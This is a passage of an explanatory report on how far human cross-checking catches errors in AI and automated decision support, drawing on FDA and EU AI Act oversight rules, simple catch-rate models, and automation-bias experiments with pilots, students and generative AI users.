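# How Much Human Cross-Checking Reduces Errors in AI Decision Support

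## The assumption and how to measure it

Decision support is machine output that informs a person's decision, such as an alert about two drugs that interact, a recommended treatment, a summary of a patient's record or a draft letter. The output is sometimes wrong, and organisations that use such tools generally rely on the person to notice by cross-checking, which means comparing the output with at least one other source before acting on it. Researchers have measured how well this works among pilots, clinicians, weather forecasters and, more recently, readers of AI-written text.

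Many people assume that an AI system's mistakes matter less when its user is an expert who also checks other sources. There are good reasons to think so. Training helps an expert recognise a dose that no patient should get. The expert can also consult other sources, such as the chart, a reference book or a colleague. And because experts answer for the outcome, they have a reason to check. A wrong output has to get past all three barriers before it does damage. To illustrate, if each barrier stopped only half of the errors that reached it, one in eight would get through (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

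That sum works only if each barrier can stop an error alone, and often they can't. Responsibility moves the expert to open the chart, the chart holds the contradicting fact, and training lets the expert see the contradiction. If a catch needs all three and each works half the time, the expert catches one error in eight and lets the other seven through. The share of errors caught therefore depends heavily on whether a catch needs all three or just one.

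People commonly picture human oversight as a row of barriers. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the researcher Johannes Walter complained that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". Lawmakers have also relied on this picture.

### Two rules that count on the expert

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, the legal basis for FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), excluded some of this software from the definition of a device. To be excluded, software must not process medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's test results or a practice guideline, and give its recommendations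 to a health care professional, since software that advises patients remains a device. Its purpose must also be to let the professional "independently review the basis" of the advice, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software. FDA does not oversee software that meets all of these conditions as a device, so the clinician's review in effect replaces FDA's.

FDA rewrote its guidance on the exemption twice in January 2026. The 6 January version replaced the 2022 version, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger noted in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that FDA issued that version without seeking public comment and that the agency's commissioner presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". The current version, dated 29 January, is final but, like FDA guidance in general, not binding.

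The full text is in a consultancy's transcript, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended users and patients, the inputs, and how the developer built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output show what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. This information lets clinicians review the output, but nobody has to show that they do so or that their reviews find mistakes. FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to run usability tests.

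FDA does not accept that a clinician can independently review advice meant for a critical, time-sensitive decision, because there is unlikely to be enough time. Software for such decisions therefore remains a device. The National Law Review reported that, under the 2026 guidance, FDA now weighs both time pressure and the level of automation when it applies the review condition. Exempt software should offer options rather than a directive, but where only one option is clinically appropriate, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends just that one, which leaves the clinician with no alternative on the screen to compare it with.

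It is unclear how far any of this will carry over to generative AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, changes no policy, and its comment period ended on 19 October. After the paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers have lobbied FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of such devices, because they say developers are best equipped to evaluate them. These groups have an obvious interest in the answer. Still, their argument is hard to reconcile with an exemption that relies on clinicians to judge the advice, and it somewhat weakens the idea that experts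 will keep checking the advice because they are responsible for the decision.

European lawmakers were more wary. Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, disregarding or reversing their output, and stopping them. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

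As of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, leaving Article 14 unchanged but postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety law already covers. The later date applies to AI in medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*. Lawmakers attribute the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities in the recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). By October only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, so suppliers still had none for human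 oversight.

The same amendment softened a training duty for firms that supply or use AI. They previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, and now have to take measures to support that literacy. AI literacy is different from medical knowledge, but it is the part of an expert's training that covers how AI fails.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the awareness duty. It argues that lawmakers put the burden on suppliers and did not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and it examines how hard the duty would be to enforce. A simpler worry is that a doctor can be aware of automation bias and still not open the patient's chart.

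### Automation bias, omission and commission

The FDA defines automation bias as the propensity to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses nearly the same words. Over-reliance is hard to measure because researchers would have to know the right amount of reliance. Automation bias is easier to measure when defined as a behaviour, namely using the machine's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Researchers can then record whether a person looked anything up.

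It leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A commission error is following machine advice that is wrong. Kahn and colleagues illustrate omission with driver assistance. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

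Their example from the UK Post Office is closer to an error of commission, and involved no AI. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches, despite substantial evidence that the system was at fault. The case is useful because other sources contradicted the system, yet people still trusted its figures and accepted the unlikely conclusion that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

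The two errors call for different kinds of checking. An expert can check wrong advice by looking up the specific claim. But if the machine fails to flag a dangerous drug combination, nothing on the screen prompts a search, and the expert finds the problem only by looking for problems generally, which is the work the machine was supposed to save.

### Four steps to a catch

The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the person stops or corrects before they take effect. To catch an error by cross-checking, an expert needs four things to go right, and the catch rate *c* is the product of their chances:

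**c = a × s × n × r**

Here *a* is the chance that an available source would reveal the error, *s* the chance that the expert opens that source, *n* the chance that the expert notices the conflict, and *r* the chance that the expert resolves it correctly. Each chance is conditional on the step before, so *s* is how often experts open a source when it would have exposed a mistake, not how often they open sources in general. Because the chances are conditional, the formula holds even if the steps are not independent. The numbers must still come from comparable people doing comparable work, so a product of figures from four different experiments is only a rough guide.

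Take 1,000 machine-written texts, 50 of which contain one error each. The chances in this example are illustrative and come from no study.

| Step | Chance | Errors still on course to be caught | Errors lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source would reveal the error | 0.9 | 45 of 50 | 5 |
| The expert opens it | 0.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| The expert notices the conflict | 0.8 | 18 | 4.5 |
| The expert resolves it correctly | 0.8 | 14.4 | 3.6 |

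The catch rate is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.29, so about 14 errors are caught and 36 get through. The rate is this low even though every step in the table works at least half the time, and three of the four work at least 80% of the time. Even if every step worked nine times in ten, the catch rate would be 0.66, and about a third of the errors would get through.

The product can never be higher than its smallest factor, so raising that factor can help most. If an employer trains these experts until they resolve every conflict correctly, the number of errors caught rises from about 14 to 18. If the employer instead gets them to open the revealing source 90% of the time, it rises to about 26.

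A source can reveal an error only if it does not share that error. Sources are independent when their errors do not tend to occur on the same cases. If one fault has made both the machine and the reference wrong, *a* is lower than the number of available sources would suggest. The explanatory material that the FDA wants software to display raises *a* for some errors but not others. A clinician can see from it that a potassium result was missing, but it will not reveal an error in the guideline that the software follows, because the display and the advice have the same origin.

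A low *s* can be reasonable, because opening every source for every output would take more time than the machine saves. Complacency means checking a machine less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant, so a researcher has to know both before calling someone complacent. Experts also spot some errors without opening anything, because the output is obviously absurd. The formula covers these errors if the expert's memory counts as a source that is always open.

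Experts notice a disagreement but fail to resolve it correctly more often than one might expect. For example, an expert can see that the chart and the machine disagree and wrongly decide that the chart is out of date. This counts as a failure of *r*, but the final text or decision looks the same as if the expert had never checked.

### Errors that the check adds

Experts also introduce errors into correct output. An override, a user's rejection of an alert or recommendation, is appropriate only if the advice did not fit the case. A doctor who overrides a valid warning adds an error, as does an editor who changes a correct date.

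Residual error is the share of final decisions or texts that are still wrong after the person's check. If *e* is the machine's error rate and *f* the rate at which people spoil correct output, then

**residual error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f**

The left-hand term is the machine's errors that the person missed, and the right-hand term is the correct outputs that the person spoiled. In the example, *e* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.29, so the residual error is about 3.6% if experts spoil nothing. If they spoil one correct text in a hundred, the total rises to about 4.5%, compared with 5% for the machine alone.

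Checking adds more errors than it removes when (1 − e)f exceeds ec, or *f* exceeds ec/(1 − e). Here the threshold is about 1.5%, and it falls as machines improve. At a machine error rate of 1% and the same catch rate, experts remove about 3 errors from every 1,000 texts, so spoiling 3 of the 990 correct ones cancels the gain. As the machine gets more accurate, a checker therefore has to spoil less of the correct output to remain useful. A study that reports only catches omits the errors that checkers introduce.

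### Three different questions

A catch rate measures only how many machine errors people stop. Deciding whether to use the machine at all requires knowing the error rate of the same people working without it, though people often quote the catch rate as if it settled the question.

Suppose the experts in the example get 10% of texts wrong when they write them unaided. With the machine they get 4.5% wrong, although they catch fewer than a third of its errors. Now take a worse machine that is wrong 30% of the time, with very vigilant users who catch 70% of its errors and never change a correct answer to a wrong one. They end up wrong 9% of the time, so if they would have been wrong only 5% of the time alone, the machine has made their results worse. Both cases are invented, but they show that decision support can't be judged by the catch rate alone.

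Two groups of experts with the same catch rate can prevent different amounts of harm, because some errors are more serious than others. Suppose 5 of the 50 errors in the example are dangerous and 45 are trivial. If one group catches 4 dangerous errors and 10 trivial ones, and another catches 14 trivial errors and no dangerous ones, both have a catch rate of 28%. However, the first group misses one dangerous error, while the second misses five. Harm also depends on what happens after the check. For example, a nurse may query the dose, or the patient may never take the drug.

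In a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices, FDA proposes to judge risk along two separate dimensions, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One is how far the software directs or takes action, and the other is how severe the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Neither dimension measures how often users catch wrong outputs.

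### How researchers measure it

The catch rate is hard to observe in ordinary work because an error that nobody catches usually leaves no record. A hospital's computers can log how often doctors override alerts, but someone must review the cases to find out whether the alerts were right.

Experimenters get round this by inserting mistakes, called planted errors, to see whether people catch them. They might change a dose in a draft or program a cockpit aid to miss a warning, then give participants the result among correct outputs. Since they know where every mistake is, they can count catches and spoiled output exactly. They can separate *s* from *n* by recording which sources each participant opened. With a comparison group that works without the machine, they can also measure whether people do better with it.

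Planted errors are usually far more frequent than errors in real work, because showing each participant 20 errors takes 400 texts at an error rate of 5% but only 60 at a rate of one in three. Participants who keep running into mistakes are likely to become suspicious and check more than they would at work. They also know that researchers are watching. Both effects probably make the measured catch rate higher than it would be in a workplace.

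Other features of these experiments lower the estimate or have an unclear effect. Participants are often students rather than experts. They know less, so they will miss conflicts that a specialist would notice, but they may also trust their own judgement less and look things up more readily. Carelessness in an experiment doesn't harm any patients, so participants may check less carefully than they would at work. The planted mistakes may also be easier or harder to spot than the errors an AI makes on its own.

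The experimenter normally supplies the source that exposes the error, which fixes *a* at 1. If that source is on the same screen as the machine's advice, *s* is also close to 1, and the experiment measures noticing and resolving. To apply the result to a workplace, one has to multiply it by the chance that a revealing source exists there and somebody opens it.

Many of these experiments used machines that are now decades old, so they are no guide to *e* for a current model. They are still evidence about people's habits of opening, noticing and resolving, which enter the formula separately from the machine's accuracy. These habits are not fully independent of accuracy, because people who rarely see a machine fail have less reason to check it. If they do check less, catch rates from experiments with frequent errors will be too high for the most accurate machines.

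## How often experts open a second source

An expert who never opens the chart can't see that it contradicts the machine. In the formula for the catch rate, *s* is the chance that the expert opens a source when it would have exposed a mistake. NASA's incident analysts had a category for pilot "complacency" by the 1970s, but psychologists first measured its effects in the early 1990s, when they began to test volunteers on desktop flight simulators. Most of the volunteers in the experiments below were students or members of the public rather than pilots or plant operators, so the results are better evidence about what makes people check a second source than about how often working experts do.

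### Watching a machine while doing other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment with 40 people using a simulated cockpit. Participants had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and pump fuel between tanks, while software monitored a set of gauges. The software usually detected when a gauge went out of range and corrected the fault. When it didn't, the participant was supposed to spot the fault and press a key.

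For some participants the software caught the same share of faults throughout, and for others that share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. People with the constant software detected 33% of the faults it missed, against 82% for people with the changeable software, and the gap was clear after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected about 97%, so the faults can't have been hard to see. The people who missed two thirds of them were presumably busy with the joystick and the fuel.

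*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first version of this experiment, with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block, and the software caught either 14 or 9 of them. A fault that neither the software nor the participant caught corrected itself after ten seconds. The experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, which gave them a reason to neglect the gauges, but also told them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

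People whose software always missed seven faults in 16 were no better at detecting its failures than people whose software always missed two, which surprised the researchers. Participants stayed alert only when the software's reliability changed. The researchers suggested that people form a fixed view of a machine early on and don't revise it as long as the machine behaves consistently. When the software was switched off for the last 20 minutes, participants who were used to constant reliability improved but still did worse than the others. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but with 24 people spread over the conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability itself.

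Software that misses two faults in 16 is also far less reliable than any an airline would use. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail just once in a 30-minute session. People doing all three tasks were worse at detecting this failure than at detecting gauge faults without software. They were also more likely to notice the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only watched the gauges did equally well early and late.

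*Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment, in which 96 people supervised automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Failure detection hardly differed between the displays, and eye tracking showed that people divided their attention about equally among them. Every participant watched all the displays at the same time, and Foroughi and colleagues think people trusted or distrusted the system as a whole. Someone who worked only with the 95% display might have behaved differently.

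Here too, participants detected fewer failures when they were busier. They also overlooked the machine's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Unlike a miss, a false alarm draws attention to the display.

### Looking things up before accepting a diagnosis

Looking something up in a patient's chart is slower and more deliberate than glancing at a gauge, which usually leaves no record. The closest laboratory equivalent to a chart lookup is a task from Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin, in which participants supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something breaks, an automated aid names the fault, and participants can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow meters and graphs. Each reading is hidden until the participant clicks on it and disappears again after ten seconds, so the computer can log what each person looked at before accepting the diagnosis.

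Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this method in 2008 to compare two ways of preparing 24 operators. One group received only a warning that the aid could fail, while the other experienced a few failures during training. The operators who had experienced failures checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, although the researchers doubted that such training would eliminate complacency. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of the participants followed it. Most of them had not checked it properly, according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012).

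People seem to learn quite specific lessons from a failure. In a second experiment from 2008, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some trainees experience faults for which the alarm never sounded. These trainees later watched more closely for faults that the alarm might miss, and they made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than trainees who had only been told that failures might occur, and they followed wrong ones just as readily. Across the experiment, 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. If the result carries over to medicine, showing hospital staff a drug interaction that the software missed will not make them more sceptical of its recommendations.

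Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with a reliable aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. The failures affected people more than the length of the reliable period did. How much a user checks may therefore depend a good deal on whether they have experienced a failure, which is partly luck when errors are rare.

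Participants in the 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues checked much more than the cockpit studies would suggest. Forty-two engineering students worked with one of three versions of the aid, after an explicit warning to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. On average, they opened 93.5% of the readings they needed. They opened 97.6% when two readings were enough, 93.1% when the check took three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart. Students with the most automated version, which would carry out the whole repair if they agreed, were the most likely to skip the extra intervention.

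Over time the students stopped opening readings that were useful but not strictly necessary, and kept opening the necessary ones. This was efficient in the simulation because the experimenters had worked out which readings would settle each case. Outside the laboratory people have no such list, and they often find problems the machine didn't flag by checking readings that seem unnecessary.

These students had several reasons to check more than the people in the simulated cockpit did. An alarm signalled when to check, which nothing did in the cockpit. Confirming the diagnosis was also their main job, and the secondary tasks were light. After a wrong repair order, students had to control the system by hand until the right one went through, so their mistakes made more work for them. Even so, 18 of the 42 followed the aid when it finally gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every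 necessary reading, so a high *s* doesn't guarantee a high catch rate.

### When a check is worth making

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that missed failures don't prove complacency. A person with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so the best policy is to check each one according to how often it fails and how serious its failures are. A machine that hardly ever fails needs few checks, and someone who followed this policy perfectly would still miss failures that happened between them. Moray argued that to show people are complacent, a researcher has to compare how often they looked with how often they should have looked.

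This is a fair criticism of the 1993 experiment, which counted detections. The 33% might reflect carelessness or a reasonable decision to concentrate on the joystick. The Berlin experiments partly answer the criticism, because the researchers worked out in advance which readings each diagnosis required and compared the operators' clicks with that list. But the list only defines a complete check. Whether every diagnosis deserves one depends on how much time and attention the check takes.

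A simple rule captures the trade-off. A check is worth making when

**p × q × L > C**

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *q* the chance that the check would catch the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through and *C* the cost of checking. The term *q* bundles together the other three steps of the catch rate, *a*, *n* and *r*.

Suppose the machine is wrong once in 100 times, a check catches 70% of errors, and an error takes an hour to fix. The expected saving from each check is 0.01 × 0.7 × 60 minutes, or about 25 seconds. That is enough to justify glancing at a chart that is already open, but not phoning a colleague. A five-minute check would save time only if the machine were wrong more than about 12% of the time, or if an error took more than about 12 hours to fix.

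The next table gives the longest check worth making for other values, again with *q* at 0.7.

| Machine's error rate | Error costs 1 hour | Error costs 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 1% | 25 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2.5 seconds | 1.7 minutes |

Many medical errors do far more harm than the loss of 40 hours of somebody's time. Moray's objection is therefore strong for routine work where mistakes do little harm, but much weaker where a mistake could injure someone. Even if the machine is right 999 times in 1,000, the figures in the right-hand column still justify nearly two minutes of checking.

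The rule also requires users to know *p* for the output on the screen, but they have only a general impression of the machine. The experiments above suggest that this impression depends heavily on how steady the machine has been and whether the user has seen it fail. People can do better than using a flat average by checking only outputs that look odd, since *p* is higher for those, but plausible errors then go unchecked. Because *s* counts only cases that contain an error, this policy can save a lot of time and still give a low *s* if the machine's mistakes look like its correct answers.

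### Who bears the loss

So far the calculation has assumed that the same person bears both the burden of checking and the loss from a mistake. In most professional work, the checker bears all of *C*, while most of *L* falls on a patient, a client or a passenger. If the checker feels only a tenth of the hour's loss, the check that was worth 25 seconds to everyone together is worth only 2.5 seconds to the checker. A checker who applies the rule only to their own time and losses will check too little by the standard of everyone affected, even if they are rational and have no false beliefs about the machine.

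Many professionals care about their patients and clients, and they also face lawsuits and damaged reputations. Holding them accountable for mistakes moves some of the loss back to them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong directions. Participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission than those who were not.

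A later experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

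Both results support the part of the common assumption about experts that says responsibility makes them check. They give less reason to expect checking in ordinary workplaces. Participants in the 2000 experiment were accountable for accuracy or overall performance, but an employee whose manager mainly tracks the number of cases closed has a different incentive. Participants in an experiment also expect to answer for the result almost immediately. A radiologist's missed finding may come to light years later or never, so the expected personal loss is smaller than the formal responsibility suggests.

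### Better machines can lower the catch rate and still reduce errors

If people check less as a machine improves, they catch a smaller share of its errors, but final results can still get better. In an illustrative case, a machine is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch 80% of its errors. Errors remain in 2% of cases, assuming the users never change a correct answer to a wrong one. If a new machine is wrong only 1% of the time and users catch just 33% of its errors, the final error rate falls to 0.67%. Even if they stopped checking completely, it would be 1%, half the original 2%. A lower catch rate is therefore not in itself a reason to reject a better machine, though it would be if the remaining errors were much more harmful than the ones the new machine eliminated.

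Real data show a similar pattern when people first get a machine. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer of the early 1990s and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that prompted them. The aid gave no prompt for six events and wrong directions for six others. The students knew that it could make mistakes and that their gauges were always accurate.

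Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not report, compared with 0.18 for students without it. But students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (88.67, compared with 83.68), because it helped them on the 88 events where it was right.

Students followed the aid's wrong directions in an average of 3.92 of the six cases, so in total they caught about 5.6 of its 12 errors, or 47%. They also failed to respond correctly to about five of the 88 events for which the aid had given correct prompts, which nearly offset the errors they caught. A student who followed every prompt, and did nothing when there was none, would have scored 88.

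These misses are hard to explain as a sensible response to a reliable aid. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% or 82% when it was 94% on each kind of failure. The attention they saved also didn't improve their performance on the joystick task, which was no better than that of students without the aid. But missing a gauge in a psychology experiment does a student no harm, and when *L* is close to zero, almost no check is worth making.

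### What users of generative AI say they do

A gauge reading or fault diagnosis is a narrow output, but a chatbot's answer can contain dozens of claims, and checking them all may take longer than writing the answer oneself. Most of the evidence on how people deal with this is self-reported.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. The researchers work at Google, which sells such tools, and at the research arm of the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public-service advertising. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. About a quarter mentioned comparing the output with another source, typically through a search engine. The share who ever do so is probably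 higher, because respondents described their methods in their own words, mostly briefly, instead of choosing from a list. The 75% includes people who only reread the text for tone or relevance.

The reasons people gave fit the cost rule well. Some said they check because they have seen the tool make mistakes, while others had stopped after a long run of good answers. Some don't check unimportant tasks, and others check because a mistake would embarrass them at work or reach a client. One respondent doesn't check because of the time it takes: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". About 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to detect.

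Researchers who write code are closer to a sample of experts than the general public is. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 accounts from a survey of such researchers in the summer of 2025. Each researcher, most of them at US universities, described one recent task and how they decided that the AI's output was acceptable. Most mainly used ChatGPT. In 52.8% of the accounts the researcher ran the code, and in 19.4% the researcher read it. Only 8.9% mentioned consulting documentation or another reference, 7.5% comparing the output with an earlier result, 2% asking a colleague and 0.4% trying another AI.

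At most one account in five describes a comparison with something outside the code and its output. This upper limit includes the few researchers who redid the mathematics by hand and assumes that no account mentioned more than one of these comparisons. Running the code is popular because it takes seconds and exposes any error that makes the program crash. But a program that applies the wrong statistical test will usually run without an error message. Some researchers would recognise the strange result from their knowledge of the field, a check mentioned in 11.1% of the accounts.

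More experienced programmers did not check in noticeably different ways, though they trusted themselves more than the tool and beginners did the reverse. Researchers' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the methods they described, but it tended to be higher among those who trusted the tool more and those who felt more capable of doing the work themselves. O'Brien and colleagues also cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which people who were more confident in a generative AI tool reported examining its output less critically. Under the cost rule, less checking makes sense if that confidence comes from the tool's good record, but confidence can also come from fluent prose.

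### What browsing records show

All of these figures rely on what people remember or choose to report. Someone who looks up one answer in 20 can truthfully claim to check "sometimes", and people asked about checking may well remember the time they did it. Records of actual behaviour are much scarcer. Kelley and colleagues note that there is little research on how people check generative AI in everyday use.

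Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 (*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the search results*, 2025). When a results page included an AI summary, users clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

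The 1% can't be compared directly with the 75% who say they check, because the 1% is a share of page visits, not of people. Many of the searches were also probably trivial. If a wrong answer would waste one minute and the summary were wrong one time in ten, a check that catches 70% of errors would save about four seconds on average, less than it takes to open a page and find the relevant passage. The browsing records don't separate those searches from the ones where a mistake would have been serious, so they don't show whether people open the source when it matters.

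## Pilots and operators with the contradicting evidence in view

Pilots can check a second source with almost no effort, because the instruments that can expose a false warning are usually on the same panel as the warning. The chance that a pilot consults them, *s*, should therefore be close to 1, and any remaining errors should come from *n* and *r*, the chances of noticing a conflict and resolving it correctly. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tested this by giving pilots and students false information from a computer while other instruments contradicted it. In three of the best-known experiments, people followed the computer more than half the time.

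The 2026 ethics article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In the "weak" form, a person follows the machine without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence, while in the "strong" form, the person knows about the evidence and follows the machine anyway. The article associates the weak form with negligence. The distinction matters in practice because telling people to look at the gauges can only help those who weren't looking. But the two forms are hard to tell apart in the early experiments, because both can end with a pilot shutting down the wrong engine, and the experiments mostly recorded what people did, not where they looked.

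### The wrong engine

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones in a flight simulator. According to a later description by Skitka, crews had to decide which of two engines was more badly damaged and shut it down. The automated system indicated one engine and the traditional instruments indicated the other. Of the crews whose electronic checklist sensed the aircraft's state itself, 75% shut down the engine it indicated, compared with 25% of crews using the paper checklist.

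A quarter of the paper group made the same mistake with no computer to prompt them, so the instruments can't have been easy to read, but the electronic checklist tripled the rate to 75%. Mosier and colleagues concluded that making a checklist more automatic discourages crews from gathering information. That would be a failure to look, or weak automation bias. The numbers are less reliable than they seem, though, because exactly 25% and 75% could come from groups of only four crews, and a result of three against one would prove very little.

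### A fire that only the computer reported

*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes a 1998 experiment in which about two dozen professional pilots, all used to highly automated aircraft, flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The displays closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400, according to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). During the flight, the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of a fire.

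Every pilot shut down the engine. Yet Aviation Today reported that the same pilots said on a questionnaire afterwards that a message from the alerting system was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right rule and had heard a reminder of it shortly before, but didn't apply it.

The pilots also missed 55% of the other planted failures, which the automation did not announce. Their experience evidently did little to prevent these misses. Students in a simpler simulation, described below, missed 41%, but the tasks differ too much to show that students are better than pilots at catching such failures.

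The 100% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 pilots. If one pilot in eight would normally have left the engine running, a sample of 24 would still include no such pilot about 4% of the time. So the experiment can't rule out that around 10% of pilots would have caught the error, but it does rule out that most would have.

When the researchers asked the pilots to explain their decision, 67% recalled at least one confirming sign of fire that had not been there. Mosier calls this "phantom memory" in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009) and reports that it also appeared in a 2001 study of pilots working in crews. It may be a side effect of expertise, since experts know which signs to expect in an engine fire.

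These memories have two possible explanations. The pilots may have glanced at the instruments and seen what they expected, in which case *n* failed. Or they may never have looked, and filled in the missing signs later when somebody asked for their reasons, in which case *s* failed. A questionnaire given after the flight can't show which happened. Either way, a pilot's sincere statement that the other instruments agreed is poor evidence that they did.

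This weakens a more reassuring finding. Mosier describes a 2004 analysis of incident reports in which pilots with equipment problems often said they had checked one indicator against another before settling on a diagnosis. They may well have done so, but they wrote the reports after the event, when it was in their interest to appear careful, and they could have had the same kind of false memory. The same doubt applies to surveys in which people say they check what a chatbot tells them.

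Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did double-check it more often and make fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Holding people accountable did reduce errors in the student experiment of 2000. Perhaps professional pilots already feel responsible for the aircraft, so a researcher's instruction adds little.

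### Is shutting down the engine a mistake?

A fire warning is in some ways an unfair test, because a real fire calls for fast action. Suppose that ignoring a real fire does 20 times as much harm as shutting down a healthy engine. If *p* is the chance that the warning is true, shutting down does less expected harm when 20*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* exceeds about 5%. A pilot could therefore see that the other indicators are normal, conclude that the warning is probably false, and still be right to shut the engine down, which the experiment would count as an error.

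The pilots' own accounts don't support the defence that they shut down as a precaution. They said that shutting down on the message alone was the less safe choice, and most of them remembered extra signs, which they wouldn't have needed to justify a precaution. The defence also doesn't explain why they missed 55% of the unannounced failures, since those failures put no pressure on them to act quickly.

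Time pressure does seem to matter, however. Mosier summarises a 2007 experiment in which pilots diagnosed problems from indicators that sometimes contradicted one another. When the indicators conflicted, pilots took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. When they had to diagnose quickly, they searched significantly less thoroughly, missed relevant information and were less accurate. Contradictory indicators made the harm from time pressure worse. This somewhat supports the FDA's position that a clinician can't be expected to review software's advice independently when a decision is critical and urgent.

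### Gauges that were never wrong

A pilot who believes the computer over a gauge isn't necessarily being foolish, because real instruments fail too. In the experiment with 80 students that Skitka reported to NASA, and that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in a journal in 1999, the students had no such reason to doubt their gauges, because they knew the gauges were always right. When asked afterwards, every student who had used the aid remembered this.

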